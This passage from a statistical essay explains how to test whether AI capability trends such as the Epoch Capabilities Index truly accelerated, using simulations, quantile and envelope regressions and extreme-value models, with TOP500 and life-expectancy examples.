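A more direct method estimates how often steady progress would produce a break as large as the observed one. It requires a model of the full data, but no theorem about resampled maxima. For the ECI, the steps would be as follows.

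1. Keep the actual release dates of all 149 models, including the gaps and the days with several releases. Any growth in the number of releases is then already part of the comparison.

2. Fit a trend without a break to the full data and estimate how models scatter around it. An ordinary line through every model would be a poor choice here, because small models largely disappear from the index by 2025 and their departure steepens the line. A line through a high percentile, with the scatter estimated from the models near and above it, is closer to what the frontier depends on.

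3. Give each release date a simulated score, which is the trend's value on that date plus a random draw from the estimated scatter. Versions of one model should share most of their draw. The observed scatter already includes benchmark error, so adding that error again would count it twice.

4. Apply the record rule exactly as in the real analysis. If two models come out on the same day, as o1-mini and o1-preview did, only the better one can be a record holder.

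5. Check that the simulated frontiers resemble the real one in other respects. They should typically have about 17 records and rise by about 11 points a year overall. If they have 30 records or rise by 19 points a year, something other than the missing break is wrong with the model, and the comparison would be misleading.

6. Search each simulated frontier for a break with the same method and the same limits on the date. Save the improvement in AIC, the two slopes and the date.

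7. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the second slope is steeper and the AIC improves by at least 5.2. If the true share is 5%, the count will usually be within half a percentage point of it. The AIC improvement is a better yardstick than the speed-up, which can be enormous merely because the first slope is close to zero.

8. Run everything again with other plausible noise distributions, and once more with a real 1.85-fold speed-up built in. The last run shows how often the method would find a break of that size if there were one.

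If a third of the simulated histories with a steady trend bent as much as the real frontier, the 17 records would be weak evidence of a change. If 1% did, luck and counting only record-setting systems would be a poor explanation for the break. A wider spread among the top systems could still produce it, unless the simulation allowed for that.

The closest published precedent is the test by Ho and colleagues that detected an acceleration in 38% of synthetic datasets that had none. They also simulated the benchmark scores, so their test covers errors in the capability scale that the steps above leave out. In a typical run, 600 models have random release dates, and each has results on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. The software estimates each model's capability from those results, fits a broken line to the frontier and reports an acceleration if the second slope exceeds the first by a set factor.

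The share of false alarms ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observed series. The 38% average is therefore not the false-alarm rate for the April 2024 break, which has 20 months of data after it and unevenly spaced release dates before it. On real data the method found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of Ho and colleagues' twofold threshold. They describe their detector as "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations. Their simulations also assume normally distributed noise, an assumption that three of four statistical tests rejected for the real scatter.

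### Four preparations and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI revisited the question with a different method, comparing eight curves by how well they predicted later data. The curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and five smooth curves that can steepen over time (log-augmented linear, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic). The comparison filled the gap that the earlier analysis had acknowledged.

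Expanding-window validation fits each curve to the early part of a series, measures the errors of its predictions for later dates, then adds one observation and repeats. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure before comparing the curves. Extra parameters do not automatically reduce this error, because a curve that has fitted noise will usually predict badly.

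Epoch AI applied the comparison to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these three measures. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

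WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a fit could easily miss a break.

The three positive results are not independent, because they cover many of the same models and the ECI includes several of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. Epoch AI also cautions that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and laboratories have worked hardest to improve models. The line for reasoning models benefits from hindsight, because the analysts chose the category after seeing that these models had done well. In this version the ECI series starts with GPT-3.5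 in March 2022, so it lacks the three older records that made the early slope steeper in the first analysis.

To see whether the choice of data mattered, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. Its main conclusions held in all of them.

| Preparation | What it contains | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at release | One point for each record holder | This is the usual series | Waits without a record add no points |
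| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants and new developers add no points, and a disappointing release stays in | The three companies are leaders chosen with hindsight |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far on each day | A long wait for a record counts | Most points are copies of earlier ones |
| Daily interpolation | Straight lines between successive records | A cluster of records doesn't outweigh a long gap | Values between two records depend on the later one |

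Epoch AI says that interpolation prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Interpolation corrects for their effect on the number of points, but not on the height of the points, which also tends to rise with the number of comparable releases. It can also let future information into the prediction test. If a window ends halfway between two records, the interpolated values inside it already rise towards a model that has not been released, unless the analyst recalculates them for each window.

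Using named releases comes closest to removing the record rule, because a model is included based on its name and developer, whether or not it beat its predecessors. But the series still follows three companies at the front of the field, and each company chooses which model deserves a new version number. A laboratory that tests more candidates before each launch will tend to launch better models, even if its typical candidate is no better than before.

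All four preparations leave out most of the models released below the frontier. If the spread at the top widened in 2024, or benchmark errors favoured the leaders more than before, all four series could show a break even if the rest of the field kept improving at the same rate.

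## Fitting quantile trends with breaks to every release

Quantile regression uses every release, including those that a frontier series leaves out because they set no record. It fits a line so that a chosen share of all releases, such as 90%, falls below it.

### Unequal weights for misses above and below

Koenker and Bassett introduced the method in 1978. If a point lies a distance u from the line, with u positive above it and negative below it, the loss at quantile τ is

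ρ_τ(u) = τ·u when u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·|u| when u < 0

At τ = 0.9, a miss of one point adds 0.9 to the loss if the release scored above the line and 0.1 if it scored below. Suppose five releases from the same month scored 90, 96, 100, 104 and 115, and we want to choose a single height for the line that month.

| Height of line | Total distance above × 0.9 | Total distance below × 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
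| 100 | 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 | 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 | 18.5 |
| 104 | 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 | 26 × 0.1 = 2.6 | 12.5 |
| 115 | 0 | 70 × 0.1 = 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 120 | 0 | 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 | 9.5 |

Raising the line by one point cuts the total penalty by 0.9 for every release above it and adds 0.1 for every release below it. The total therefore falls as long as more than a tenth of the releases are above the line. With only five releases, a single one above the line is a fifth of them, so the fitted line rises to the top score. With 100 releases, it would stop rising when about ten were left above it.

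At τ = 0.7 the line is at 104, and it would stay there if the top score were 500 instead of 115. Moving a point further up doesn't change a sloping line either, if the point was already above it. One exceptional system can therefore distort the fit much less than it distorts a running maximum, provided several others also lie above the line.

An upper quantile also doesn't rise just because more systems come out. If quality is normally distributed, the best release's average lead over the mean more than doubles when the number of releases grows from 10 to 1,000, but the 90th percentile stays 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Extra releases only make the estimate of that percentile more precise, reducing its standard error from about 0.34 standard deviations with 25 releases to 0.17 with 100. This assumes that quality is distributed the same way among the extra releases as among the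 others.

A wider spread raises the quantile line, but by less than it raises the frontier. In the earlier example, increasing the Gumbel noise scale β from 4 to 6 raised the frontier by 8.4 points relative to the average, but raised the 90th percentile by only 3.3.

### Adding a bend

Li, Wei, Chappell and He (2011) developed a quantile version of the broken-line fit and used it to study how the running speed of land mammals depends on their mass. With calendar time in place of mass, the model is

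Q_τ(t) = a(τ) + b(τ)·t + c(τ)·max(0, t − T(τ))

Q_τ(t) is the height of the τ line at date t, and a, b, c and T have the same meanings as in the least-squares broken line. All four parameters can differ between quantiles, so the median may bend in one year while the 90% line bends in another or stays straight.

The analyst searches over candidate break dates as in the least-squares fit, but minimizes the total quantile loss at each one. For a fixed date, this minimization is a linear programming problem, which software solves exactly. Searching over dates is harder because the loss can have several local minima. *Bent line quantile regression via a smoothing technique* (Zhou and Zhang, 2020) smooths the problem, then estimates the date and slopes together.

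*Estimating Structural Changes in Regression Quantiles* (Oka and Qu, 2010) lets all the coefficients change at a break, so the two segments need not meet. The method can estimate several break dates at once. It can also fit several quantiles together by adding up their losses, with the same break dates for all quantiles but separate coefficients for each. The R package *QR.break* (Qu, Oka and Messer, 2025) lets the user choose the quantiles, the maximum number of breaks and the shortest segment allowed.

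The joined version usually suits AI releases better. The whole field is unlikely to jump in level on a single day, and a model that allows jumps can fit noise more easily.

### Testing whether the bend is real

As with least squares, a better fit doesn't by itself establish a break. Qu proposed two tests in 2008 that start from the fit without a break. Each release above the 90% line counts +0.9 and each one below it counts −0.1. If the line describes the whole period equally well, the running sum of these values fluctuates around zero. If there is a break, too many releases in some part of the series fall on one side of the line, and the sum moves away from zero.

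In a sample of 100 releases, ten lie above a flat 90% line. If all ten came out in the second half, each of the first 50 releases contributes −0.1, so the running sum at the midpoint is −5. Dividing by √100 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 3 gives −1.67. The test statistic is the largest absolute value over all dates, so it is at least 1.67. That exceeds the 5% critical value for this simple case, 1.36, and the test rejects a constant level. If two of the ten came out in the first half, the value at the midpoint is only −1.0.

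When the fit includes a trend, the test also multiplies each value by the release date and sums the results. This matters because a straight line through an accelerating series leaves too many releases above it at both ends and too few in the middle.

This is the SQ test, which covers a single quantile. The DQ test searches a range of quantiles as well as dates. Neither test requires estimating how densely the releases lie near the line. Oka and Qu note that the tests therefore keep their power when a series has several breaks. Their procedure starts with the DQ test, adds breaks one at a time until a further test finds no more, and then checks each quantile separately.

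In simulations with 100 time periods, the DQ test at the 5% level detected a small break about 27% of the time, a medium one 83% and a large one 99%. Nominal 95% confidence intervals for the break date, calculated from one quantile, contained the true date in 87–92% of runs with the small break and 93–97% with the large one. Using seven quantiles together made the date estimates noticeably more precise when the noise was normal. When the noise had heavy tails, median regression often estimated the date much better than mean regression.

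Oka and Qu's confidence intervals and the published critical values can't be applied directly to a trend in release data such as Q_τ(t). Oka and Qu assume that the explanatory variables behave similarly throughout each segment, but a calendar date only increases, and they say that trending variables need separate treatment. It's safer to compare the observed test statistic with its values in simulated series without a break, as described earlier for the frontier.

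They also assume that releases on the same date are independent, and that earlier releases don't help predict whether the next one will fall above its quantile line. Six sizes of one model released together violate the first assumption, and a developer whose models always do well violates the second. Simulated or resampled data should therefore keep each model family together, and preferably each developer.

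### Breaks that affect only part of the distribution

Oka and Qu applied their method to quarterly US economic growth from 1947 to 2009. Economists already knew that growth had become less volatile in the 1980s. The DQ statistic was 0.994, above the 5% critical value of 0.906, and the estimated break date was the first quarter of 1984. Even with about 250 observations, the 95% interval for that date spanned almost seven years, from the third quarter of 1977 to the second quarter of 1984.

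Separate tests found the break at the 65th and 80th percentiles but not at the 20th, the 35th or the median. Booms had become weaker, while recessions were as severe as before. A trend fitted to the average would not have shown most of this change.

Their second dataset is closer to a database of releases, because it has many observations for each date. It contains the blood alcohol levels of 10,800 drivers under 21 who were involved in accidents in California between 1983 and 2007, with 108 drivers per quarter. More than 60% of the levels were zero, so the analysis used quantiles from 0.70 to 0.85.

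| Estimated break | 95% interval | Policy change nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, first quarter | 1984 Q1 – 1986 Q1 | National drinking-age law, July 1984 |
| 1992, second quarter | 1991 Q2 – 1992 Q3 | Federal and state beer tax increases, 1991 |

The intervals are much narrower than the one for economic growth. In this kind of data, doubling the number of observations per date halves the width of the interval, other things being equal, which is a strong reason to use every release. At the 85th percentile, the separate test detected only the second break. Alcohol levels fell less at the higher quantiles, so the policies seem to have had less effect on heavy drinkers than on light ones.

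A break that is significant at one quantile but not at another doesn't show that the two quantiles differ, since the second test may have missed a smaller break. Refitting both lines in each resample and taking the difference between their values of c tests this directly.

### How high a quantile the data can support

A higher quantile is closer to the frontier, but its estimate depends on fewer releases. Suppose that 100 systems come out in the two years before a break and 100 in the two years after it, with Gumbel noise of scale 4. Suppose also that every quantile line steepens by 7 points a year at the break, which is about the change in slope that Epoch AI reported for the frontier. The usual large-sample formulas then give these standard errors.

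| Quantile | Releases above the line, each side | Standard error of the change in slope | Standard error of the break date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 1.4 points a year | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 25 | 2.0 points a year | 4 months |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3.1 points a year | 6 months |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.4 points a year | 9 months |

The change is 5 standard errors at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 1.6 at the 95th. Even with 200 independent releases, the break date estimated from the 90th-percentile line is uncertain by about a year either way.

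The number of releases matters separately on each side of the break. If only 30 precede it, about three lie above the 90% line, and those three largely determine the early slope.

The last row of the table is the least trustworthy because its formulas rely on a normal approximation that fails far out in the tail. *Extremal Quantile Regression*, by Victor Chernozhukov (2005), distinguishes three cases by how the number of observations beyond the line changes as the sample grows. If the line cuts off a fixed share, such as 10%, the ordinary theory applies. If the share shrinks but the number still grows without limit, the estimates are still approximately normal, but their variance depends on the shape of the tail. If the number settles at a fixed value, such as five, the estimates are not normal however large the sample, and their distribution has to come from extreme-value theory.

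A 95% line through 100 releases has five releases above it and is better treated as the last of these cases. A 99% line has one release above it and behaves much like a maximum, so the bootstrap problems and remedies described earlier also apply. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) treats very high quantile lines as approximate boundaries, which connects them to envelope methods that place a line above all or nearly all of the data.

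Fitted lines can also cross, which true quantiles can't do. If the 90% line is 8 points above the median at the break and then rises by 12 points a year while the median rises by 18, the two meet after 16 months. After that, the model implies that fewer than half of all systems score below its 90% line. Crossing within the range of the data usually means that the upper line is based on too few releases or that a straight segment is the wrong shape. Using the same break date for all quantiles makes crossing less likely, and some software can prevent it, but neither corrects a badly chosen shape.

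### What several lines reveal together

If all systems improve by 10 points a year and then one thing changes, the slopes afterward would be roughly as follows.

| Change | Median | 75% line | 90% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system improves 5 points a year faster | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gumbel scale β grows by 1 point a year, average unaffected | 9.8 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Only the best quarter of releases improves 5 points a year faster | 10 | 10 | 15 |
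| Only the best twentieth improves 5 points a year faster | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the lines stay parallel, which is the clearest sign that the field as a whole has sped up. In the second, they fan out, so the frontier bends upwards while the average system keeps its old pace. The third row has a break only in the top quantiles.

The 90% line misses the change in the last row because the best twentieth of releases already lay above it, and a quantile line doesn't respond to how far above it they are. The reasoning models of 2024 made up about a twentieth of that year's releases on the ECI, so a 90% line could easily miss a jump at the frontier that year. A flat upper quantile is evidence against a broad acceleration, but it doesn't rule out one confined to a couple of laboratories.

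### Supercomputers slowed from the bottom up

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by their measured speed at solving a large system of linear equations. Each list gives the speeds of the fastest and slowest machines on it and the total for all 500, in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations a second) or exaflops (1,000 petaflops).

| Series | Earlier growth | Later growth |
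|---|---|---|
| No. 500 | 91% a year until 2008 | 55% a year from 2008 |
| Total | 81% in the year to June 2013 | 23% in the year to June 2014 |
| No. 1 | 94% a year, June 1993 – June 2013 | 36% a year, June 2013 – November 2026 |

*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015), by the list's editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, gives the rates for the last machine. The totals come from The Register's *Top500* (2013) and eWeek.

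The bottom of the list slowed about five years before the total did. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) explained that very large new machines had offset the weaker growth at the bottom until June 2013. China's Tianhe-2 alone had 33.9 petaflops, equal to more than half of the total's 61-petaflop growth in the first half of that year. An analyst looking only at the total or the leader would have dated the slowdown to 2013.

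The leader's growth rates are also the most sensitive to a single system. The first rate ends with Tianhe-2, which still ranked first in 2015, and the second starts with it. If Tianhe-2 had been half as fast, the rates would have been 87% and 44% instead of 94% and 36%.

Strohmaier and colleagues looked at newly installed systems without special processors and traced the 2008 break to slower growth in the number of processor sockets per system. That number grew by 29% a year until 2008 and by only 7% a year afterwards, while performance per socket grew by a steady 45% a year. Together, these rates imply that performance per system grew by 87% a year before the break and 55% a year after it, close to the growth seen in the last machine on the list. This explanation makes 2008 much more convincing than a date based only on the shape of a curve.

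The latest lists have a different pattern. In November 2020 the last machine ran at 1.32 petaflops and the total was 2.43 exaflops (TOP500, 2020). By November 2026 the figures were 2.857 petaflops and 19.57 exaflops, according to the Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Over those six years the total grew by 42% a year, about the same as in the six years before, but the last machine's speed grew by only 14% a year, so the total does not show how much growth has slowed at the bottom of the list. The average machine was 3.7 times as fast as the last one in 2020 and 13.7 times as fast in 2026.

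A single machine can still account for most of a short-term change in the total. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the total rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflops in the half-year to June 2026, and the new leader, China's LineShine, supplied 2.2 of those 3.7 exaflops. In the next half-year the total grew by only about 4%, while the entry level rose by 7%. TOP500 (2026) reports that the top ten did not change in November.

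The TOP500, however, includes older machines as well as new ones. Machines stay on the list until faster ones push them off or their owners retire them, so a slowdown can result from slower replacement as well as from weaker new machines. Feldman (2017) found in *TOP500 Meanderings* that the average time a system spent on the list had tripled since 2008. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Until 2012, lists had averaged about 190 new systems.

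Missing machines affect the two ends of the list differently. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*, so the listed No. 1 was probably not the fastest in the world for part of the period since then. A few missing machines at the top barely change No. 500. But the list includes only machines whose owners choose to submit results, and 翁 reports the organisers' view that new hardware increasingly goes into large AI clusters instead of traditional supercomputers. If hundreds of large clusters are missing, the slow growth at the bottom since 2020 is weak evidence about computing as a whole.

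### Weak systems pull the line down

The main weakness of quantile trends is that the 90% line depends on everything below it. The TOP500 limits this problem because its cut-off keeps weak machines out, but most databases of AI models have no such cut-off.

Take 100 releases with ten above the 90% line, and add 100 small models that all score far below it. Twenty releases must now lie above the line, so it drops to what used to be the 80th percentile. With Gumbel noise of scale 4, that is a fall of 3.0 points, although no strong system has become any worse. More generally, if a share w of the dataset consists of such weak models, the 90% line of the whole dataset is the

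1 − 0.1/(1 − w)

quantile of the serious ones. When w is 0.75, the supposed 90% line is only their 60th percentile.

An influx of small models therefore looks like a slowdown. If they then disappear from the database, the line rises by as much as it fell, and progress seems to speed up. If their share fell from half to nothing over a year, a 90% line that should rise by 10 points would rise by 13. The ECI is open to this false speed-up because small models have largely disappeared from its data by 2025.

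One partial remedy is to fit the trend within a fixed category, such as the largest model in each family or all models above a set size. The category has to be defined by something other than the score. It also has to keep its meaning over time, which is difficult for model size because a model that counted as large in 2021 may be small by 2025, and newer small models can outperform older large ones.

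Another option is to take a fixed number of top systems from each period, for example the fifth-best release of every half-year. Weak models can't affect this series. It's also much steadier than the maximum. In a large sample with an exponential tail, the standard deviation is 1.28β for the best score and 0.47β for the fifth-best, or 5.1 and 1.9 points when β is 4. But the score at a fixed rank rises when more laboratories make serious attempts. Doubling their number raises both the best and fifth-best scores by about 0.69β. The last place on the TOP500, which is a fixed rank of 500, has the same property.

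An analyst can also keep all the releases and weight each one's loss in the fit. If every model family has a total weight of one, six sizes of the same model together count as one release. Weights can also keep the mix of small and large models constant from year to year, as long as every year has some of each. They can't make up for small models that nobody tested, and a large weight on two or three releases makes the line almost as erratic as a maximum.

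Fitting both the 90% line and a fixed top rank helps because they fail in different ways. Extra weak models lower the line without moving the top rank. Extra serious attempts raise the top rank, and they also raise the line if they reduce the share of weak models in the dataset. For example, if the dataset has 100 weak models, doubling the serious attempts from 100 to 200 moves the line from the 80th to the 85th percentile of the serious attempts. The analyst should therefore also check the share of weak models. If it stays constant and both series bend upwards at about the same date, a growing number of releases can't explain both bends. A wider spread among the strong systems could, since it raises both series.

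## Fitting an upper envelope to every release

A 90% quantile line leaves a tenth of the releases above it, whereas an upper envelope marks the top of all the releases. Methods for fitting an envelope differ in what they assume about the releases near the top. The strictest method assumes that every score is correct and that no system could have scored above the boundary. Others allow for measurement error, limit the influence of a few exceptional systems, or assume a particular shape for the upper tail.

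### The lowest line above every point

The deterministic envelope is the line with the smallest total distance down to the points, on condition that no point lies above it:

minimize Σ (a + b·t_i − y_i), subject to a + b·t_i ≥ y_i for every release i

Fitting this envelope is a linear programming problem, which Aigner and Chu proposed in 1968 for estimating how much firms can produce from given inputs. A quantile line becomes the same envelope once τ is so close to 1 that leaving even one point above the line would increase the total penalty.

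The total distance depends only on the line's height at the average release date. The solution is therefore the line that is lowest on that date, and it usually touches just two points, one before that date and one after. To allow for a break at a given date T, the analyst adds the term c·max(0, t − T). The problem stays linear, and the broken line usually touches three points.

Suppose six systems come out a year apart, in years 0 to 5, and score 100, 112, 115, 129, 136 and 150. The table shows the envelope's slope in points per year, first with these scores and then with the year 3 score wrongly recorded as 139.

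| Data | Straight envelope | Envelope with a break at year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 9.5 | 6.5, then 10.5 |
| Year 3 score 10 points too high | 13 | 16.75, then 5.5 |

One bad score makes a speed-up look like a slowdown. It also tilts the straight envelope so much that by year 5 the line is 15 points above the best system.

Weak systems can also change the envelope, because they shift the average date. If two more systems came out in year 5, however poor, the average date would move past year 3. The straight envelope would then pivot around the bad point, and its slope would drop from 13 to 5.5.

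Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, explain why this method has no ordinary standard errors. The envelope is the maximum likelihood estimate if the shortfalls below the boundary follow an exponential distribution. But the range of possible scores depends on the boundary's parameters, so the usual theory of maximum likelihood doesn't apply. AIC and BIC lose their justification for the same reason.

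Aigner and colleagues also cite Timmer's 1971 study of US farms, which shows how sensitive an envelope can be in real data. The estimated coefficient of labour was 0.60 with every observation under the envelope, but fell to 0.33 when Timmer used only 98% of the observations. Aigner and colleagues call the choice of that percentage essentially arbitrary.

The running maximum is also an envelope. It is the lowest curve that never falls and has no point above it, which economists call the free disposal hull. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) also requires the boundary to be concave, meaning it never gets steeper, so a DEA boundary fitted against calendar time can't show an acceleration. Daouia, Laurent and Noh (2015), who describe the R package *npbr* for boundary estimation, add that both methods underestimate the true boundary.

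### Separating error from shortfall

Stochastic frontier analysis, which Aigner and colleagues introduced, lets a system score above the frontier through luck or measurement error:

y_i = a + b·t_i + v_i − u_i

Here v_i is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_v. The shortfall u_i can't be negative. In the standard version it is half-normal, meaning it is the absolute value of a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u.

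If e is a release's distance from the frontier, positive above it and negative below, its probability density is

f(e) = (2/σ) · φ(e/σ) · [1 − Φ(λ·e/σ)]

where σ² = σ_u² + σ_v², λ = σ_u/σ_v, and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The factor in square brackets makes points above the frontier less likely than points below it. When λ is very large, points above the frontier are almost impossible, and the model approaches a deterministic envelope. When λ is zero, the bracket is always one half and the model is an ordinary regression.

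The analyst chooses the parameter values that maximize the likelihood, which is the product of the densities of all releases. To test for a break, the analyst replaces the straight frontier with a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) and repeats the fit for each candidate date T. The evidence for a break is how far the best of these likelihoods exceeds that of the straight frontier, though the analyst should use simulated series without a break to set the threshold.

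A basic stochastic frontier model adds little to an ordinary regression for estimating slopes. It assumes a constant distribution of shortfalls, so the frontier runs parallel to the average line, 0.8σ_u above it. Least squares then estimates every coefficient correctly except the intercept, as Aigner and colleagues note. Using the model therefore means assuming that the frontier and the average system change pace together.

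If small models disappear from a database and the average shortfall drops from 15 to 5 points over two years, the average line rises 5 points a year faster than the frontier. A fit with constant σ_u would attribute much of that extra rise to faster progress at the frontier. Letting σ_u vary with the release date avoids the problem in principle, but it requires estimating from the data how much of the spread is shortfall at each date.

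That is hard to estimate even once. Only the asymmetry of the points around the line distinguishes shortfall from error, and that asymmetry is slight when the error is large. In one set of simulations by Aigner and colleagues, σ_u was 0.83 times σ_v and the true frontier was at 1.0. With 100 observations, the estimated frontier averaged 0.62. The mean of the data was about 0.41, so this average was almost two thirds of the way from the true frontier to the mean.

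The method estimated almost no shortfall in their two real datasets. Shortfall made up less than 0.5% of the total variance for the US metals industry and about 0.5% for US agriculture. The fitted frontiers were nearly identical to ordinary regressions.

Technology scores could easily give the same result. The Gumbel noise in the earlier examples has its longer tail above the trend, whereas a stochastic frontier assumes the longer tail is below. Fitting one to such data usually gives an estimated shortfall of zero, so the frontier coincides with the average line. A database with many small models does have a long lower tail, but the estimated shortfall then mostly reflects how many small models it includes.

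### Frontiers that tolerate a few outliers

Partial frontiers lie slightly inside the cloud of points, so no single system determines them. *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* recommends them when nobody knows whether the measurements are accurate.

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed the order-m frontier, which is the expected best of m systems drawn at random. For n releases with scores sorted from lowest to highest, it equals

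Σ y_(j) · [(j/n)^m − ((j − 1)/n)^m]

where y_(j) is the jth lowest score. For the eight invented releases in the first section, the highest score is 112 and the expected best of three is 106.9. If someone had recorded the 112 as 132, the maximum would rise by 20 points and the order-3 frontier by 6.6.

With m fixed, extra releases of the same quality don't raise this frontier, because it gives the result of a fixed number of attempts. The earlier check for a rising release rate, which draws the same number of releases from each year and rebuilds the maximum, uses almost the same idea. As m grows, the order-m frontier approaches the ordinary maximum. Even when m equals n, the frontier is the average of all the bootstrap maxima, so the top release has a weight of only about 63% in a large sample.

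Cazals and colleagues proved that for fixed m the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An analyst can therefore calculate ordinary standard errors for it, which isn't possible for a maximum. Cazals and colleagues suggest trying a few values of m. For a trend in releases, m should probably be no larger than the number of serious attempts in the period with the fewest.

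Aragon, Daouia and Thomas-Agnan proposed a quantile version in 2005. It marks the score that a chosen share of comparable systems falls below, so raising the top score further does not change it. The order-m frontier moves by a share of any error in the top score, however large.

Both methods were designed for firms, and they compare each firm with all firms that use no more input. If release date replaces input, each system is compared with everything released so far, so the frontier is slow to show a break. After four years of steady releases, a 90% quantile frontier would not start to bend until five months after a break, even without noise, because only then would more than 10% of all systems postdate the break. Calculating the frontier separately for each half-year avoids this delay.

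Weak systems lower both kinds of partial frontier. If half the releases in a period are small models with no chance of leading, the best of ten draws is roughly the best of five competitive ones. With an exponential tail of scale 4, this halving lowers the order-10 frontier by about 2.8 points.

### Tests for a changing boundary

The boundary-regression literature has few tests for change. *Hypotheses tests in boundary regression models* (2014) develops two, one of whether the distances below the boundary keep the same distribution and one of whether the boundary always rises. With release date as the explanatory variable, the test of distances could reveal that small models are becoming rarer in the database. But neither would detect a change in the boundary's slope alone if the boundary keeps rising.

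A boundary can change direction, however, if the method doesn't force it to keep improving. Daouia and colleagues give the best men's 1,500-metre time of each year since 1966 as an example. The boundary falls steadily from 1970 until about 2000 and then suddenly rises. They note that until 2000 it was very hard to distinguish natural from synthetic EPO, a hormone that some athletes use for doping. A running record would have shown only a flat stretch after 2000.

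*Detecting distributional changes in samples of independent block maxima* (2015) describes tests for breaks in a series of each period's highest value. The tests compare the values before and after every possible break date, and different versions respond mainly to a change in the level, the spread or the upper tail. They assume that without a break all the maxima have the same distribution, so steady progress alone would trigger them. An analyst would first have to remove the trend, then use simulations to find critical values that account for the trend having been estimated.

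### Modelling the best few systems of each period

Extreme-value regression starts from a theorem about maxima. If a period contains many independent draws from one distribution, their maximum approximately follows a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, provided that a stable limit exists:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets the level, the scale σ sets the spread, and the shape ξ describes the upper tail. The distribution is Gumbel when ξ = 0, has a hard upper limit when ξ is negative, and has a power-law tail when ξ is positive.

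To add a trend and a break, the analyst lets the location change over time:

μ_t = μ₀ + μ₁·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The data are the best scores from each half-year or year. These scores depend on how many systems came out, but the model can correct for that. With a Gumbel tail, the analyst adds σ·ln n_t to μ_t, where n_t is the number of serious, separate attempts in the period. The slope and break then describe the quality of a single attempt.

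Using only the best system in each period discards much of the data, so a common extension uses the top few. The previous section's example has 100 releases in the two years on each side of a break, Gumbel noise of scale 4, and a trend that steepens by 7 points a year. If the scale and break date are known, the estimated change in slope has a standard error of about 5 points a year using the best system of each half-year and about 2.3 using the top five, compared with 3.1 for the 90% quantile line. The gain comes from assuming a shape for the upper tail, and it disappears if that shape is wrong.

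### Medford's study of best-practice life expectancy

*Best-practice life expectancy* (Medford, 2017) applied this model to the highest life expectancy in any country each year. Demographers dispute whether this series follows a straight line or has breaks. The data cover 241 countries and territories. Data for 37 of them come from the Human Mortality Database and start in 1900 at the earliest, and data for the rest come from the United Nations and start in 1950. For a few years, the highest value was an implausible figure from an eastern European country such as Belarus or Ukraine, so Medford used the second-highest value instead.

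Medford looked for breaks with an ordinary broken-line regression, then fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution with a linear trend to the data from the years after the last break. All values in this table are in years except the shape parameter.

| Series | Start of fit | Rise per year | Scale σ | Shape ξ | Projected median, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, at birth | 1955 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0 | 95.1 |
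| Men, at birth | 1950 | 0.16 | 0.75 | −0.46 | 85.9 |
| Women, at age 65 | 1967 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.43 | 30.0 |
| Men, at age 65 | 1984 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.29 | 23.7 |

Life expectancy at birth rose more slowly after its break, while life expectancy at 65 rose faster. Medford attributes both changes to the shift from infections to heart disease that Vallin and Meslé described. Allowing for the breaks also lowers forecasts of life expectancy at birth below those of Torri and Vaupel, who used a constant rate since 1900 and projected 96.6 years for women and 88.4 for men in 2050.

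The standard errors of the slopes are only 0.003 to 0.005 years per year, but they are calculated as if each break date were known. The calculation also assumes that successive maxima are independent once the trend is removed, although the same country often leads for years. Medford accepts that this probably makes the standard errors too small.

To see how much the dependence matters, Medford refitted the model to every second and every third year. The slopes barely changed, so the trend seems reliable, but the shape parameter ξ changed too much for the estimated tail to seem reliable. For men at birth, ξ went from −0.46 to −0.73 with every second year and −0.99 with every third. For men at 65, it went from −0.29 to 0.13 and −1.05, so whether the model implied an upper limit depended on which years it used. Medford attributes the changes for men at 65 to a shortage of data, since the thinned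 series had only 15 and 10 values.

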